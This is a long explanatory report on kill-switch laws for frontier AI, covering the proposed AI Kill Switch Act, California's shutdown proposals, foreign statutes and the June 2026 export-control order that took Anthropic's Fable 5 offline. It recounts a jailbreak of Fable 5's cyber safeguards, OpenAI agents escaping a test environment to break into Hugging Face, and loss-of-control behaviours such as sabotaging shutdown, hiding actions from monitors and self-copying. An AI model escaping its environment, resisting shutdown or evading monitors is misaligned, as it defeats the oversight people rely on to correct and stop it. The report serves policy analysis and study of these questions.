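# Government-mandated kill switches for advanced AI: risk reduction, user trust and the move to less controlled systems

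## What a kill switch for an AI system is

A kill switch for an AI system is any means of quickly disabling or restricting it. In debates about AI law, the term can mean either a shutdown capability (the technical and organisational ability to stop a system) or the legal power behind a shutdown order (a binding government instruction to stop or restrict one). Lawmakers who propose kill switches mostly have in mind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. None of these models has a physical off button. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, pointed out that a strong AI system runs across many computers at once, so it cannot be stopped by unplugging one machine. An operator's options depend on how the model runs and who holds a copy of it.

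### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill known as SB 1047, defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference. Weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers and runs inference, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do. Stopping a model completely therefore means stopping inference wherever a copy exists.

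A hosted model is fairly simple to shut off. The provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers reach the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send it requests. Claude and the models behind ChatGPT work this way. If the provider stops answering requests, customers have no copy of the model to run.

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download. People who have a copy can use and modify it without restriction, as the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets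 out a detailed menu of emergency measures for AI developers but excludes open models because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them.

Agents can be hard to stop even when their models are hosted. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks through tools, accounts and other software, with little human oversight. The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes the model inside an agent from the program around it. When a model is told to send an email, it only produces a request. A separate program, which holds the password to the email account, sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so somebody can stop it by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, even if the model keeps producing requests. But several companies may run different parts of one agent, so stopping one part can leave others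 running. Tasks the agent has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent may also still be carried out after it stops.

### Where an operator can intervene

The narrowest intervention blocks a single request. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reported that it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, an entire company's account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

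A provider can block particular users, or everyone except those on an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues suggest such a list for customers like emergency services and energy companies, so that they could keep access when others lose it. A provider can also leave every account open but remove a capability, for example by disabling web browsing, filtering out anything that looks like malicious code or a viral genome, or letting the model answer questions but not execute tasks. A milder measure is to cap the number of requests per hour, which slows harmful use without ending the service.

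Broader measures apply to the whole model or to the computing power it runs on. At this level, "shutdown" covers several acts with quite different consequences. A provider can withdraw a model from the market while keeping the weights safe on its own machines. It can disconnect the power to the part of the data centre that hosts the model. It can also decommission the model, which may include destroying the associated data and hardware and may be impossible to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues list all of these, together with a ban on putting the model back into service until independent reviewers approve. They call the full range "deployment corrections", a term now used in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Despite its title, the bill also covers slowing and restricting systems.

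A narrow stop disrupts fewer people, but the operator must know which account or capability is dangerous and be able to isolate it. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get past a model's safeguards faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The same problem arose in practice in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

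### Capability and authority

Perez's example of the simplest stop is an escalator's red button. Anyone within reach of the button has the capability to stop the escalator, but they may not have the authority. London's railway byelaws prohibit stopping one except in an emergency, on pain of a fine. With AI systems, there can also be authority without capability. A government might have clear legal authority to order the shutdown of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but nobody would be able to carry out the order.

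People who are able and allowed to stop a machine may still not do it. In February 2026 an escalator at a Boston-area station trapped a man by his clothing, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Any of the riders could have pressed the stop button and was entitled to. Perez therefore argues that the term "kill switch" hides most of the problem, because a law about stopping AI has to settle who may act, on what evidence, and whose judgement counts, as well as whether the machinery works.

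There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, no stop occurred. Among the cases in which somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For informational, economic or societal harms, such as those from deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, it was mostly legal or institutional. Some practical means of intervening existed, but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical. Judgements about what could have happened are uncertain, particularly when language models make them, but the pattern suggests that a law granting authority alone would often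 leave no technical means of stopping the systems that act most independently.

### Who holds the switch

The phrase "kill switch" also runs together three arrangements that distribute capability and authority differently.

In the first kind, the developer controls the switch and decides when to use it. OpenAI's internal emergency brake is an example. According to Axios, an automated monitor reads the reasoning an agent writes out as it works and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A law can require such a switch and still let the company decide when to use it. SB 1047 would have required developers to build the capability for a "full shutdown" and to describe when they would use it.

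Other proposals leave the switch with the developer but require the developer to use it when the government orders. Most current bills take this approach. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would empower the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue the order. According to the news agency Anadolu, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would check afterwards that it had. The government would have no button in one of its own buildings and no direct access to developers' servers. The German broadcaster DW concluded that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven firms.

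A government could instead hold the technical control itself, or control a licence that the system needs to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license". Unless somebody renewed the licence, the system would stop without anyone having to order a shutdown. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thought that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

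An objection to one kind of kill switch may not apply to another. The fear that officials could access a company's servers and turn off a model themselves is a serious objection to government-held controls. The AI Kill Switch Act does not work that way, though it raises its own questions about when officials should be able to compel a company to act.

### What a shutdown is not

A shutdown applies to a system that is already running, while a pause in development applies to systems that do not exist yet. A company could pause all its training runs and still serve its existing models to millions of people. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Perez observes that such proposals leave open how anyone would halt a model already in use.

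A licence to release is permission that a developer must obtain before launch. In June 2026 the US president signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. Licensing would not make shutdown powers unnecessary. The US aviation regulator, for example, certified the Boeing 737 MAX and later grounded it, in March 2019.

The closest equivalent to a kill switch is a product recall. A manufacturer that recalls a car has to get it back, or at least get it repaired. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it and cut off its use in one step, because customers never had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

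### From Seoul to Congress

The loose use of the term goes back at least to May 2024, when sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sloan (2024) reported the agreement in Fortune under the headline *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*. In the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they define themselves. That is closer to a conditional pause, and it had no legal force. The EU's AI Act, also of 2024, went further in one respect, requiring that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed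 it a month later. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The message did not discuss the shutdown requirement.

Two events in the summer of 2026 brought the idea to Congress. The first was the June order to Anthropic, which relied on export-control powers because no American law dealt specifically with halting an AI system in operation. The second came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman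 Ted Lieu, 2026), cited both events as reasons for the bill. The bill has not become law.

Supporters expect the Act to make people more willing to use AI. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, argued in the same announcement that control systems are how earlier technologies "earned the trust to scale". Three years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a shutdown can break the products customers have built on a model and lead those customers to switch to a competitor. If they switch to an open-weight model running on their own machines, its developer can't shut that copy down, even if ordered to. Does a legal mandate lower the risk from advanced AI, or does it reduce trust and send people to systems that have no kill switch?

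## What the laws and bills require

As of early December 2026, no US law requires AI developers to be able to shut down their models, and none gives officials a power designed for ordering a shutdown. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would do both. Officials could issue an order under the Act only if the company, the system and the event all met its definitions, and the two incidents that the sponsors gave as reasons for the bill may not meet them.

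### The AI Kill Switch Act

The draft from Lieu's office is dated 13 July 2026, ten days before the bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill and gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties as the draft. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

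An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties through an API, a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Organisations that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the Act's passage and every year after that, and could raise or lower the dollar thresholds.

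Covered companies would have to maintain four technical capabilities:

- stopping inference
- ending users' access
- suspending an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shutting the system down

The draft contains no definition of "shut down", so it is unclear whether a company would have to do anything beyond the first two.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures that match the severity and immediacy of a risk. A company might slow inference, limit access or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, or move customers who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, but the Secretary could leave them out of the final rules.

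A shutdown order requires more than a credible risk. The Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four types of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
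- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The draft gives a non-exhaustive list of examples of loss of control: a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Read literally, the definition would also cover a customer-service agent that pursued the wrong objective but did no damage. The main limit on the power is that the action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

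Perez criticises the bill for responding to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. The wording does require a completed incident, but only one of the four types of incident requires any harm. If a model was caught hiding its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could issue an order before anyone was hurt. The Secretary could not act on a forecast, however strong, that a model was about to do something dangerous.

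The reporting deadline may cause more trouble in practice. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, so it could comply fully and still not tell the department about an emergency for two weeks.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it was running), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary. The order would stay in effect while the company asked the Secretary to reconsider.

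The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty could be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about a seventh of daily revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene, which might matter more to the largest firms than the fine.

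### Four test cases

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the hardest of the four to classify. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agent behind the Hugging Face breach combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not released, and quoted OpenAI's statement that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation". Under the Act, an event is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion has a sensible rationale. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and they might test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order.

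The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the open internet, so the government could argue that the break-in happened outside the test, even though it began inside. OpenAI could reply that the draft also excludes "other structured testing" and doesn't require a controlled environment for it. The government could issue an order only if its reading prevailed, and Broadband Breakfast lists the question as unresolved. The draft lets CISA revise only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology, although Roll Call reported that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers. Congress would therefore have to fix the testing exclusion itself.

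The bill may not cover a model used only inside its developer's business. Suppose a company has a new model write code and run experiments, and the model gains access to its own weights without permission while pursuing a goal nobody gave it. This is a covered incident because nobody is testing the model. But the company is a covered entity only if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earns $500 million from it. On a narrow reading of "such technology", the system that misbehaves must be the same one the company sells, so an order against the internal model would be impossible. Broadband Breakfast seems to read the bill this way, since it describes covered systems as those offered to third parties.

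However, the narrow reading would awkwardly exempt every new model until at least the January after its release, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. On a broader reading, a company would qualify through its existing commercial models, and the Secretary could then act on any sufficiently large system the company operated, released or not. The definition of covered technology supports the broader reading because it does not require a release. On either reading, a laboratory that had built a powerful model but sold nothing would be exempt unless the Secretary changed the definition by rule.

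An order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been hard to justify under the Act. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass the model's safeguards and get it to find security vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The danger was that people might misuse the model. Nobody had shown that it had caused deaths or large losses, or had concealed anything.

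The loss-of-control definition might allow an order. It refers to goals that the "developer or operator" did not intend, and elsewhere the draft distinguishes operators from users, so a model following a jailbreaker's instructions arguably pursues a goal that neither intended. But all the draft's examples concern a system acting against instructions or controls, and Amazon's work might itself count as red-teaming. An order would be possible if criminals used a jailbreak to kill ten people or cause $100 million in damage, because the developer would not have intended that conduct.

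An order would mostly not reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. This depends on the phrase "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A download page isn't obviously similar to a hosted service, since the developer plays no part in running the copies. A business that runs a copy only for its own staff does not offer it to third parties. A cloud company that sells access to the model could be a covered entity if it earned enough from those sales, but an order would stop only that company's service.

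The draft is least clear about developers that publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it. The hosted service could make such a developer a covered entity, which would have to be able to stop inference of its covered technology. The draft makes no exception for copies the developer does not control. Read literally, it would require the developer to be able to stop those copies too, which is impossible, and this might discourage large companies from publishing weights. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, and could settle the question either way.

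### The bill's prospects and its rivals

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, with Moran as its only cosponsor. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame duck session, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, which has improved his position.

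Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, but the president can veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He saw signs that kill switches might get that many votes, though he thought the evidence was clearer for tighter controls on chip exports.

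Three other federal proposals overlap with Lieu's. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it closer to a licensing law than to a shutdown power. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which resembles a pause in development.

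The FRONTIER Act could also affect state shutdown laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the version introduced in July would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That list does not include shutdown powers, but a state shutdown law that relied on audits and incident reports could still conflict with the bill. According to a summary that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published on 19 November, the bill would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules.

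### California's two attempts

SB 1047 would have imposed a shutdown duty earlier in a model's life than the federal bill. The California Legislature's text required a developer to have the capability for a full shutdown before it began training a covered model. Perez explains that a full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models would therefore not have had to stop copies on other people's machines. The bill extended the duty to operators of computing clusters in some circumstances. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. But it gave no public official the power to order a shutdown. Perez considers the AI Kill Switch Act the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running system.

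After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law gives officials who receive such a report no power to stop the model.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how Governor Newsom partly changed his mind. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, he asked state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November.

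The report proposes letting state officials order an immediate halt. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but developers could challenge it in court. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

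The developer would have the first chance to act. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could step in when the developer "cannot or will not" contain the danger. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would work with their cloud providers to prepare containment procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would periodically test these procedures, checking that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days under SB 53.

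The Californian power would probably fit the OpenAI incident and the internal model better than the federal bill does, because its trigger is the danger a model poses and its containment procedures extend to training, before customers use the model. It might still not have applied to Fable 5, because officials would have needed compelling evidence that the jailbreak threatened a catastrophe and that Anthropic could not or would not deal with it. The proposal offers little more than the federal bill for open-weight models. Al Bayan notes that the report acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent servers.

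None of this is law yet. Saxena reported that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and that Newsom wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. If it doesn't pass, his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, may take it up. Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

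### Laws already on the books

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own safety policies, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. He finished before California published its report. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's requirement applies only when a customer has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The provider must then revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

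Perez says his list is probably incomplete. He also excluded laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and measures that suspend only a single user, so other definitions would give a different count. The policy frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but Perez found no commitment in them to being able to stop a model already in use.

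Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to build in a stop button or its equivalent. The person overseeing the system for the customer decides when to use the button, and regulators have no power over it. A customer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities, but the system can keep running for other customers.

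Under Article 93, the European Commission can itself require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the model's availability on the market and does not extend to shutting down the running system. Customers of a hosted model would lose access either way, but after a withdrawal the company could presumably continue to use the model internally.

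According to Perez, national authorities' powers over high-risk systems that present a risk began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act set the same date for the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so the stop-button duty in Article 14 may not bind providers yet.

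Korea has the provision that most resembles an emergency kill switch. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This trigger is stronger than the American bill's in one way, because officials don't have to wait for an incident. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a switch it was never required to install. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

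Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the national law that assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension or recall. China's rules mainly control content. Under its 2023 regulation on generative AI, officials can order a service suspended if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

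Even these laws leave most practical details unspecified. Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully explains how the companies running different parts of a system should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The California proposal partly addresses coordination by involving cloud providers in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly settle what must be preserved by requiring companies to keep the weights and telemetry. The rules for restarting are the least developed. An order under the federal bill would have no expiry date and no stated conditions for lifting it. California's officials would have to lift theirs once the imminent danger had passed, but the proposal does not specify who would have to prove that or with what evidence.

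## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Fable 5, the model on general sale, was offline for nearly three weeks.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, because it thought no developer could make a model completely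 resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials threatened export controls over a telecoms company's access, and that Anthropic revoked it. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

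Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

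An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

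Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic left its other models running.

### The staged return

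Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks reached an impasse two days later. The government made its first concession on 26 June. A second letter from Lutnick, which Axios described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

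Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its domestic and international partners. It had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

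### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were meant to block. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the technique bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. In his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the control only after he declined. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model.

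Anthropic said that officials gave it no details of the threat when they set the deadline, and only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

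Anthropic disclosed in a later post that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The security expert Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, largely agreed with Anthropic. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found that the researchers had to do manual work to turn the model's repairs into working test scripts, and that the technique did not unlock the most powerful abilities of Mythos. She also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier suggests that she was wrong about whether it could be fixed but right about the effect on defenders,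 because it blocks the technique but raises more false alarms. Anthropic took up to eighteen days to produce the classifier, so it could only meet a 90-minute deadline by withdrawing the models.

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes a test of incremental risk from a test of capability. On the first, a government asks whether a model gives an adversary anything that other models don't already offer, so Anthropic's comparisons matter a great deal. On the second, it asks only whether the model has a dangerous ability, whatever other models can do. Hoefer sees a serious case for the capability test, since nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

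The administration seems to have combined the two. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That argument is incremental, but it concerns the whole model rather than what the jailbreak released. To justify the order on those grounds, the government would need to show that the technique, or a similar one, could reach the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

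The public evidence does not show this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. But Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific finding. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own test results, though Moussouris's review supports them. Anthropic has the stronger technical argument based on what is public, but a weaker answer to the complaint that it could have paused access while the two sides looked at the evidence.

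According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on goods, software and technology. It can impose a control on a single company through an "is informed" letter, a private written notice that specified transactions now need a licence. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

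Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter, which the law firm Mayer Brown described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Mayer Brown thought the government had a factual basis for worrying about those users, but found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

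The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The rule would clearly apply if Anthropic gave a foreign person a model's weights, but it is much less clear that Anthropic releases any technology when a model answers someone's question.

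Most of the precedents suggest that export controls do not cover remote access to a model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power.

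Commerce could make two arguments in reply. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Commerce could argue that access resembles a transfer if it lets someone reconstruct much of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

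The other argument is that the models' answers could count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone build.

The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who were nearly everyone it affected. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, considered the legal framework at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

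On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. Ted Lieu, one of the four members, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks after the letter.

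Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later but did not give up the legal theory. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

### Who lost access

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's own foreign employees also lost access, and they had to wait until 26 June for permission to use Mythos 5. Rozenshtein observed that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

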